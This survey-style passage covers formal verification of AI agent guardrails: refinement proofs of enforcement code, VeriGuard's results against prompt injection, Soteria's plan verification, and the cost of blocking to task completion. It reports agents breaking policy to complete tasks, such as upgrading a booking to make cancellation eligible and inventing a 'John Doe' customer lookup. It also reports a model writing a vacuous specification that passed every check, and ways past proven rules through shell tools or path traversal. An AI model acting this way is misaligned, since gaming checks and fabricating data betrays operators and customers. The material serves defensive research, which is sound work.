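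A Dogwood rule could add up the refund requests on an order and block the sixth of the ten $100 refunds that the retailer's agent made. According to the AWS documentation, however, a rule can use only the history of one policy session. If each conversation with a customer is a separate session, ten refunds in ten conversations would all go through. Supplying a running total to an ordinary Cedar rule, as described earlier, avoids this and keeps the solver's proof, but the retailer's own code then has to count refunds still in progress.

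## Proving that the enforcement code obeys the policy

The retailer's cap on refunds per order depends on a running total kept by an ordinary program. Suppose a payment fails, then goes through on the second try, but the program doesn't add it to the total. The constraint layer then compares the wrong total with the cap. Checking the policy can't reveal this mistake, because the policy is correct. To rule out such mistakes, the team has to prove that the code obeys the policy.

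### Contracts and loops in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language as well as a verifier, so the programmer writes the conditions next to the code. A precondition, marked `requires`, must hold when a method starts, and any code that calls the method has to guarantee it. A postcondition, marked `ensures`, must hold when the method finishes. The retailer's method for paying refunds could require that the new refund plus the total already paid is at most $500. Dafny would then reject any program that calls the method without first guaranteeing that the condition holds.

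Verifying a loop requires an extra technique, because a verifier can't check every possible number of repetitions. The `RunAgent` method below lets an agent take at most `maxSteps` steps.

```dafny
method {:extern} Step() returns (done: bool)

method RunAgent(maxSteps: nat) returns (steps: nat)
  ensures steps <= maxSteps
{
  steps := 0;
  var done := false;
  while steps < maxSteps && !done
    invariant steps <= maxSteps
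    decreases maxSteps - steps
  {
    done := Step();
    steps := steps + 1;
  }
}
```

The `invariant` line gives a condition that must hold before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny proves it by induction. The condition holds at the start because `steps` is zero and `maxSteps` can't be negative. Each pass runs only if `steps` is less than `maxSteps`, so adding one can't exceed the limit. The invariant therefore still holds when the loop ends, which proves the postcondition. The `decreases` line gives a quantity that shrinks with each pass and can't shrink forever, so the loop must end, provided that each call to `Step` returns.

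If the loop's test used `<=` instead of `<`, the agent could take one step too many, and Dafny would report that it can't prove the invariant.

An SMT solver does most of this reasoning, but the programmer often has to supply the invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes these annotations as a barrier to wider use, because most developers have never studied the logic behind them.

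The programmer also decides how much the postcondition covers. A version of `RunAgent` that returned zero immediately would satisfy the postcondition without letting the agent do anything. Dafny would still accept the program without the `ensures` line, but no other code could rely on the limit.

### Matching the code to a simpler model

A real layer is more complex than one counter, so Moon and Varshney model it twice. Their abstract model is short and contains only what matters for the policy, and their concrete model follows the data and control flow of the actual program. Both are transition systems, so each has a set of states and rules for moving between them. When the language model proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the system emits an event $e$ and moves to state $s'$. The event represents an effect on the outside world, and a rejected action produces an event with no effect.

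A policy is then a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on a single step. The abstract model has a policy $\Pi_M$ and the concrete model has a policy $\Pi_I$. To connect the two models, someone defines which abstract states correspond to which concrete states, and does the same for events. The concrete model refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- R1 (start): the two initial states correspond.
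- R2 (step): from any pair of corresponding states, whenever the concrete model can take a step on action $a$, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event and a corresponding new state.
- R3 (safety): if the abstract step satisfies $\Pi_M$, the concrete step that it matches satisfies $\Pi_I$.

The faulty refund counter shows how this catches a bug. The abstract state for one order is a single number $t$, the total refunded. The program keeps a list of payments and a stored total $c$. A concrete state corresponds to $t$ when the payments add up to $t$ and $c = t$. When the retried payment of $100 goes through, the program adds it to the list but not to $c$. The payments then add up to $100 more than $c$, so no value of $t$ corresponds to the new state. R2 fails, and the proof can't be completed until somebody fixes the code.

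The main theorem makes two assumptions. The abstract model must satisfy $\Pi_M$ at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and the concrete model must refine it. The conclusion is that in every run of the concrete model, whatever chose the actions,

$$\forall i:\quad \Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

The proof takes five steps.

1. Take any language model and any run of the layer with it, and write down the actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$ that the model proposed.
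2. By R1, the concrete and abstract states correspond at the start.
3. Apply R2 to the first concrete step. This gives an abstract step on the same action, ending in a corresponding state, so R2 applies again to the next step. Repeating this builds an abstract run with exactly the same list of actions.
4. The abstract model is safe for every list of actions, so it is safe for this one.
5. By R3, every step of the concrete run satisfies $\Pi_I$.

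The language model acts only in the first step, where it produces a list of actions, and nothing after that depends on how it chose them.

The argument is short because the difficult part is R2, which has to cover every kind of action and every branch of the code. R2 usually also needs supporting facts. For instance, Moon and Varshney's proof relies on the length of the recorded history matching the step count.

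The theorem is about the concrete model, which still isn't the program that runs. An executable version in Dafny has contracts tying it to the concrete model, and Dafny's compiler translates that version into Python. The trusted base includes the compiler and the small piece of code that passes the language model's choice to the layer as a typed action. The concrete model also leaves out concurrency, so the theorem doesn't rule out simultaneous transfers producing a wrong total.

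### PocketFlow

PocketFlow, the framework that Moon and Varshney verified, has only about 100 lines of code. It represents an agent's workflow as a graph. Each node does some work and then emits an action, and a central loop follows the edge with the matching label to the next node. The verified version of this loop accepts four types of action and enforces three rules:

- The agent may read a file only if its path is under a chosen workspace folder.
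- The agent may call only the tools on a list.
- The agent may take another step only while it is under a limit on the number of steps.

The file rule in the Dafny theorem requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the rule uses an ordinary text comparison, the path `/work/../payroll.xlsx` passes, even though the two dots lead out of the folder. Anyone deploying the layer would need to make sure it resolves such paths before the check.

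Moon and Varshney built a pipeline to generate the models and proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the framework's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the Dafny. When Dafny rejects a proof, the pipeline sends the error back for repair. The team ran the pipeline four times in total on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. The language models used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (pieces of words) per run. The team also ran the compiled Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only the permitted ones.

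This is a small test. Larger frameworks have dozens of action types and run many things at once, and Moon and Varshney leave frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

### A safety condition about an empty list

A language model that has to write both a specification and its proof can make the job easier by specifying whatever the code already does. Dafny would accept the result, but the specification wouldn't rule out any bug in that code. Moon and Varshney therefore put an information barrier in the pipeline. The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the implementation. A later step receives the code and builds the model, but can't change the property.

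The specification then has to pass three gates. They adapt the tests for vacuity and mutation described earlier to proofs about code.

| Gate | What the pipeline does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Parses the Dafny and checks its types | Success within 30 seconds |
| Vacuity | Strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs | Dafny rejects the stripped version |
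| Discrimination | Has a language model plant a plausible modelling error | Dafny rejects the altered version |

The team also ran the pipeline without the barrier to see what difference it made. For the document workflow, the dangerous action is reading a document that isn't on the approved list. The template had no fields for documents, only a list of tool calls and a list of allowed tools. With the barrier in place, the language model used the tool fields to represent documents, so the rule "every tool call is on the allowed list" meant that every document the agent reads is on the approved list.

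Without the barrier, the language model noticed that the template didn't fit and left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. The safety condition was still

$$\forall x \in \text{tool\_calls}:\quad x \in \text{allowed\_tools}$$

but the list was always empty, so the condition was true whatever the agent read. This specification passed all three gates and Dafny verified it. The gates had damaged other parts of the proof, such as the facts about the step count, and Dafny duly rejected the damaged versions. None of them tested whether the tool rule could ever apply to anything.

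Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that each part of the safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. The barrier helped in this case, but one workflow doesn't show that it would always prevent the problem. Even the successful version depends on somebody noticing that "tool call" now means "document".

Empty proofs are common when nobody asks for stronger ones. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler translates into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a condition defined in the specification.

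The 1.9% figure needs careful interpretation, because a useful postcondition can be written directly in the method without referring to anything else. The 94.7% figure is harder to dismiss. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the code solves the problem. Vempaty and colleagues attribute this to how people report results rather than to the pipeline, whose example prompt contains no postconditions.

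Even a proper postcondition can be too weak to rule out incorrect code. Suppose a method should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer is at least zero. A method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies this specification. In Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, which always ties the proof to a separate specification, 11% to 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of problems.

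### What a shell action does to the theorem

Suppose a developer adds a shell to PocketFlow's list of allowed tools, so that the agent can run any command. The action is now

$$\text{call}(\text{shell},\ c)$$

where $c$ can be any text. The tool rule checks that "shell" is on the list, which it always is. The rule about file paths applies only to read actions, and a shell command that prints the payroll file is a tool call. Both rules hold, the refinement proof still works, and the agent has read a file outside the workspace.

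Only the step limit still restricts the agent, which can run at most `maxSteps` commands. But a single command can contain a loop that deletes a million files, or start a program that keeps running after the agent stops.

The developer could try to add a rule about $c$, but the text of a command reveals little about its effects, which is why Tether runs each command in a sandbox first. Moon and Varshney conclude instead that the agent should be given narrow actions. An action such as "read document 17" can do only one thing, so a rule about it governs a known effect. This makes the agent less flexible, and a coding agent without a shell may not be very useful.

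### VeriGuard proves the policy function

Google's *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the function that decides whether to allow an action, but not the surrounding code that calls it.

A user starts with a request in English, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny", and also writes the conditions that the function must satisfy. Another step looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. The system then generates tests and repairs the function until it passes. Finally, a verifier for Python called Nagini tries to prove

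$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This notation, called a Hoare triple, means that if the preconditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold when the function $p$ starts, the postconditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the language model receives Nagini's error and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which covers prompt injection, planted memories and other attacks in ten settings such as finance and commerce. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded on the three other models either.

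These results are good, but they don't show that the proof helped. The team also tested a guardrail that gave a language model the same information and asked it whether each action complied with the policy. That guardrail also stopped every attack, although it completed only 40.2% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the team added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the verification stage. The proof may matter for inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain, but this experiment couldn't measure that.

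The other two benchmarks test access control. VeriGuard made every decision correctly on questions about hospital databases. On a set of web tasks with rules about which users may do what, its accuracy was between 95.1% and 97.2%, depending on the language model. AGrail, a guardrail that relies on a language model's checks instead of proofs, scored 98.4% on the same web tasks.

A verified function can still make wrong decisions because much of VeriGuard is outside the proof. A language model writes the conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to check them by hand. Another language model supplies the function's arguments at run time by reading the agent's input and output as text. If an attacker's email persuades that model that the recipient works for the company, the function receives a wrong argument and allows the message, even though its code is correct.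 PocketFlow's verified loop doesn't have this gap, because it checks the same typed action that it then carries out.

The code around the function matters too. Miculicich and colleagues kept the policies the same and varied what happened after a "deny". The figures are averages over the four kinds of attack, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
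|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

In the fourth row, the policy function returned a verdict but nothing forced the agent to obey it, so about one attack in eight got through. Proving the policy function correct can't reveal this kind of mistake, but a refinement proof of the enforcement loop could, because the loop would emit an event that the policy forbids.

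### The cost of producing proofs

Until recently, few companies verified their code, mainly because it took so much work. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. An operator would be unlikely to put that much work into a constraint layer that its developers change every week.

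Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this because writing proofs suits language models unusually well. A proof checker rejects every invalid attempt, so a model can keep trying no matter how many mistakes it makes. Early results were modest. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites 2025 work in which language models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a verified file system.

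Progress in 2026 was much faster. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days with the help of Claude Code, including the time spent building the proof framework from scratch. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and runs on several processor cores. The proof has about 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq, and the work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel. The work still needed a lot of expert direction. The researchers designed the overall approach and the intermediate specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

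Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that an arbitrary, unverified program running in xv6's sandbox can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those already open when it starts. As in containment verification, this holds whatever the program does. A constraint layer with a shell tool would need a similar guarantee from the system underneath it. But the researchers haven't proved non-interference, so the theorem doesn't rule out the program learning another program's secrets.

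Anthropic and the company Theorem proved a simpler property at a larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude proved that 239 compiled test programs never crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports, and the work led to fixes for hundreds of bugs. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof, also built with AI models and expert guidance, about a complete program on the x86 processors that most servers use. In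 mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The Anthropic project could cover so many libraries partly because nobody had to write a specification for each one. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that each library already came with a fuzz harness, a short program that passes random data to the library to look for crashes. Software combined the library and its harness into one program and generated the statement that this program never crashes. Claude then wrote the proof, and Rocq checked it. However, a harness uses the library in only one way, and *Pre-QED* shows that such a proof can hold while the library still has bugs.

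Absence of crashes is also a weak requirement for a constraint layer, since a layer could approve every refund without crashing. The retailer needs a proof that the code blocks what the policy forbids, so someone has to write down what that is. OpenNET reports a stronger result of this kind from the same project, a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib decompression code conforms to the published standard for the format. Engineers had agreed on that standard long before the proof, but a company usually has no comparable document for its refund policy.

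*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post by a verification company, describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes, including some for race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because in a fully automatic run the AI also chooses the model and the specification.

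Long machine-written proofs also make the checker's correctness more important, since nobody is going to read 1.6 million lines. The proofs for Tether and Cedar rely on Lean, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August 2026 on soundness bugs in Lean's official checker. Such bugs can let a false theorem through, and AI agents are now very good at finding them. Kleppmann was therefore too optimistic about Lean when he thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker.

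Lean has since added four more checkers. Under heavy supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, which means it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche go wrong, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. A team can now run its proofs through all the checkers with one command, and an invalid proof would have to get past every one of them.

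## Verifying plans before they run, and the cost to task completion

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move them to a different flight. The agent cancels the old booking, then tries to pay for the new one with a card that isn't on the customer's profile. The policy forbids this, so the constraint layer blocks the payment. Allowing the cancellation and blocking the payment both followed the policy, but the customer now has no flight.

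An agent may also complete a task by breaking the rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that received full marks on the benchmark even though it cancelled a booking without checking whether the customer had already flown. The agent had first upgraded the booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation.

### Safe success rate

The safe success rate (SSR) counts only the tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule. For $n$ tasks,

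$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and $V_i$ is 1 if it broke at least one rule along the way.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and proposes 200 forbidden actions. The layer blocks 188, or 94%. The other 12 go through, each in a different task, and the agent completes ten of those tasks. It breaks no rules in the remaining 88 tasks but completes only four, because it usually gives up or keeps repeating a blocked call. The agent completes 14 tasks in total, but only four without breaking a rule, so its safe success rate is 4%.

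The 94% is a share of actions and the 4% is a share of tasks, so a layer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. To tell whether blocking caused the failures, we also need to know how many tasks the same agent completes safely without a layer.

### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest of its three designs, the model calls tools directly. In the second, the same model also acts as a planner and as a verifier that can reject a proposed call. The third adds the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times with each design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

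The verifier here is a language model, and no formal proof backs its judgments. If it rejects three proposals in one turn, the system allows the third anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs.

With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of forbidden proposals. But the safe success rate was below 5% in all but one of the 12 combinations of model, design and task type, where it was 5.3%. The table compares the first design with the third.

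| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and was slightly higher with one in three of the four rows, so these results don't show that blocking reduced it.

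Almost all of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345 and got into an account. The verifier's published instructions require it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, so it would probably have approved this lookup too. That may explain why so few runs were free of violations even though the verifier stopped 94% of the forbidden proposals. Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed rule, which ordinary code could check, that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session.

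The study gives better evidence that using a verifier increases computation. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one.

The effect of longer conversations depended on the model. Without a verifier, GLM-4-9B completed 17.3% of airline tasks within 15 turns and 28.7% within 30. With the policy-aware verifier, it completed 20.7% and 25.3%. GPT-OSS-20B gained almost nothing after 15 turns. In a separate retail test, where it did much worse overall, it completed 3.2% of tasks with a limit of 15 turns and 5.2% with a limit of 30. Limits of up to 80 turns brought no further gain, and safe success stayed near zero at every limit. The experiment varied how long an agent could keep trying, so we can't conclude from it whether blocking hurts completion more on long tasks than on short ones.

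### What agents do after a block

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules and newer models and found a small drop in task completion. Their layer checks each call against a policy written in Lean. In tests of five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the layer, 68.9% when a blocked call returned only a refusal, and 70.9% when it also returned the broken rule and a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could easily be due to chance.

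The cost may be small partly because these agents seldom did anything the layer needed to prevent. Without the layer, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The agents also recovered poorly after a block, later carrying out only 5.5% of blocked actions properly without hints and 9.1% with them.

On a second benchmark, DTap, the same layer cut completion of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The team had let the agents read data but not change it. Telecom tasks rarely require changes, and completion there stayed at about 75%. So blocking reduces completion much less when the policy leaves a permitted way to do the task.

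The agent also has to find a safe way to finish the task. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective services fail, such as a scanner that must check a file before upload, and blocked agents from continuing without the protection. With blocking alone, DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 tasks safely. When the blocking layer also gave guidance on how to recover, it safely completed all 35 runs that ended normally. GPT-4o mini's safe completions rose from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33. The agents had the same tools in both conditions, so the improvement came from the guidance.

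Software can sometimes correct a blocked call automatically. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search in Lean that looks for a small change to the call and proves that the policy permits the result. Of 1,613 denials in their recorded runs, 252 came from a wrong argument, and the search repaired 88 of those, usually in about two milliseconds. Most repairs changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method. The team ran the search after the recorded runs, so no agent has yet used its results.

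Changing an argument couldn't fix the other denials. Many of those calls needed the customer's approval or an earlier step the agent had skipped. A missing step is easier to add before the task begins, which is the idea behind plan verification.

### An airline cancellation plan

Soteria, a system that He and colleagues built at Princeton University and the company Snowflake, checks a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan in a small programming language, as states joined by transitions. A transition can call one tool and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take the transition.

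Their example is a request to cancel reservation RES123 under two rules. The agent must first check that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. Here is a faulty plan, where $h$ is the number of hours since booking:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate $h$ | Decide |
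| Decide | None | Cancel if $h \le 24$, otherwise Refuse |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan ends at Done or Refuse. It looks sensible, but it never checks for flown flights.

To find the mistake, the verifier keeps a log of the tool calls along every path through the plan. At the end of each path, it uses Dafny to try to prove

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\ \ \exists c' \in \text{FlownCheck}:\quad c' \prec c \,\land\, \text{id}(c') = \text{id}(c) \,\land\, \text{result}(c') = \text{true}$$

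This rule has the same form as the earlier one about checking a ticket before cancelling it ($c' \prec c$ means that $c'$ comes first), but it also requires the check to confirm that the customer hasn't flown. On the path to Done, the log contains a cancellation but no check, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the broken rule to the language model, which can revise the plan up to eight times.

The repair adds a state after the lookup to call the missing check, and a guard that sends the plan to Refuse if the customer has flown. A plan that made the call but continued regardless of the result would still fail, because the formula requires the result to be true.

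Real requests often combine several procedures, such as a cancellation and a refund. Soteria therefore keeps a library of sub-plans that the team has already verified, and the model can use each one as if it were a single tool. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan length from 11 states to 8. The verifier accepted 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

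### Contracts, progress and compliance

The verifier must prove three properties of each plan. Let $\Sigma(s)$ be a formula expressing everything known about the plan's variables when the plan reaches state $s$.

**Contracts.** Each tool has a contract, with a precondition and a postcondition like those of a Dafny method. If the plan calls tool $a$ with inputs $v$ under guard $g$, the verifier must prove that the precondition $P_a$ holds:

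$$\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$$

The tool's postcondition then becomes part of what is known in the next state.

**Progress.** Some combination of values must make it possible to reach each state before the end, so $\Sigma(s)$ must be satisfiable. The agent must also always have a way forward, so at least one guard has to be true:

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \lor g_2 \lor \cdots \lor g_n$$

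In the cancellation plan, the guards $h \le 24$ and $h > 24$ cover every case. If the second were $h > 48$, the plan would get stuck on a booking made 36 hours ago, so the verifier would reject the plan.

Compliance means that every path to the end of the plan must satisfy every policy rule, as in the proof about flown flights. Soteria rejects plans that loop back to an earlier state, so the number of paths is finite.

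As with other safety proofs, a plan that always refused would still pass.

Checking the whole plan helps with rules about what must happen later, which a monitor can't enforce. For example, the verifier can reject a plan if any path writes a file and never reads it back.

### Why a monitor is still needed

The language model that carries out the plan may not follow it. Soteria shows the model a flowchart of the remaining steps but normally lets it call other tools. This is useful if the customer also asks the agent to look up a second booking. A stricter mode permits only the planned calls and would block that harmless lookup. The planner may also run out of attempts before the verifier accepts a plan, in which case Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

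Soteria's monitor checks each call against the contracts and policy rules before it runs. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step. The agent can then use the plan to return to the task.

Both the plan's proof and the monitor depend on the tools' contracts. The monitor stops the task when a result violates a tool's postcondition, but a wrong result can still satisfy it. For example, if the airline's tool for checking flown flights wrongly reported that a customer hadn't flown, the verifier and the monitor would both accept the cancellation.

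### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing tasks. Soteria had no violations with any model. Its safe success rate averaged 46.9% over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, 1.7 times the 27.5% average for the best alternative in each combination.

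One alternative was AgentSpec, the rule-based monitor described earlier, using rules translated from the team's formulas. The table shows safe success rates averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.0% | 42.0% | 70.0% |
| Retail | 33.1% | 29.8% | 56.8% |
| Toolathlon | 5.2% | 2.9% | 14.0% |

This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the value of verifying the plan, because the team never ran Soteria's own monitor without a plan. When they added the components one at a time on the airline tasks, verification contributed little by itself and the monitor made the largest difference. With GPT-5.4-mini, the safe success rate was 44% with an unverified plan, 46% after adding verification, 50% after adding sub-plans and 60% after adding the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%.

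Having any plan may also account for much of the gain. Without a plan, Opus 4.6 made the expected change to the records in 57% of the retail tasks that required a change, and it often passed the customer to a human after looking everything up. With Soteria, it always made the change.

Most of these results come from a single attempt at each task. The team repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions per plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, although AgentSpec still allowed violations. Soteria also reduced task completion on Toolathlon, where Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail, counting those in which it broke rules, and 18.6% with Soteria.

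Planning can also be expensive in conversations, because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn. An airline task run on Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

The perfect conformance means that the agents obeyed 98 formulas, the same ones that Soteria's monitor enforces. A language model drafted the formulas, and the team checked them by hand for a few hours per benchmark. The team also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

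At least two of the published formulas are still looser than the rules they represent. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case. The retail formula for authentication requires only that the agent has already looked up a customer, so the "John Doe" lookup would satisfy it. Sah and colleagues treated such lookups as violations, so the safe success rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

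### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence. Seven claims got the lowest grade, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The two claims graded Moderate are that no agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models produce temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time.

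The verifier tax is one of the seven. The reviewers started its rating at High and lowered it one level each for weaknesses in the study, its narrow set of simulated tasks, and the lack of a second study. But the original results don't support the reviewers' wording of the claim, "Enforcement reduces SSR", because safe success was no higher without the verifier. Repeating the experiment wouldn't provide that support unless the agents could safely complete a reasonable number of tasks to begin with.

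Soteria appeared after the review's main search in May 2026. By the same criteria, the evidence for its success rates would drop at least two levels because it comes from one study on simulated tasks.

The grades are less informative about results that follow from a proof. The reviewers also gave a grade of Very Low to the claim that runtime enforcement of temporal rules achieves full conformance. That claim rests partly on Agent-C, which has a theorem about completed runs. Another experiment could reveal a wrong formula or a bug in the software, but it couldn't make the theorem more or less certain.

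Only one person did the review's original screening. When three of the reviewers repeated the search in September, they found only 13 of the 38 included studies. They also found ten earlier studies that the first search had missed and that all three judged eligible.

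## What can be proved about neural networks themselves

Proofs about a constraint layer assume that the language model may propose anything. They hold however badly the model behaves, but they provide no information about how it will behave. Proofs about the network itself would provide that information. Researchers can now routinely prove properties of small networks with numerical inputs, but the methods are far from working on a frontier language model.

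### The verification problem

A trained network is a fixed function $f$ that turns one list of numbers into another. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem as

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \psi(f(x))$$

where $X$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\psi$ is a condition on the output. As with the refund rules, a verifier looks for a violation, and the property holds if it can prove that there isn't one.

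The most common property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network classifies a given image correctly and keeps the same label when each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$. This is a modest property, since a proof covers only that image and the small changes to it. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) explains that researchers settle for it because proving an animal classifier correct would require a formula for which pictures show dogs, and anyone who had that formula probably wouldn't need the network.

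Engineers can specify more useful properties for networks that control machines. The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe how two aircraft are moving, so an engineer can define a dangerous situation as a range of input values and state which advice is acceptable in that situation.

### Intervals and linear bounds

Most verifiers use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs from ranges of its inputs, one layer at a time. The simplest version uses intervals. If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ and each input lies between $l$ and $u$, then

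$$l_y = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u + W^- l + b$$

Here $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. Increasing an input with a negative weight lowers the output, so the output's lower bound uses the upper end of that input's range.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example small enough to do by hand. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

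Both lie in $[-2, 2]$. If the next layer computes $z = y_1 + y_2$, adding the intervals gives $[-4, 4]$. But $z$ is $2x_1$, so its true range is $[-2, 2]$. The interval method allows $y_1$ and $y_2$ to equal 2 at the same time, although $y_1 = 2$ requires $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, which makes $y_2$ zero.

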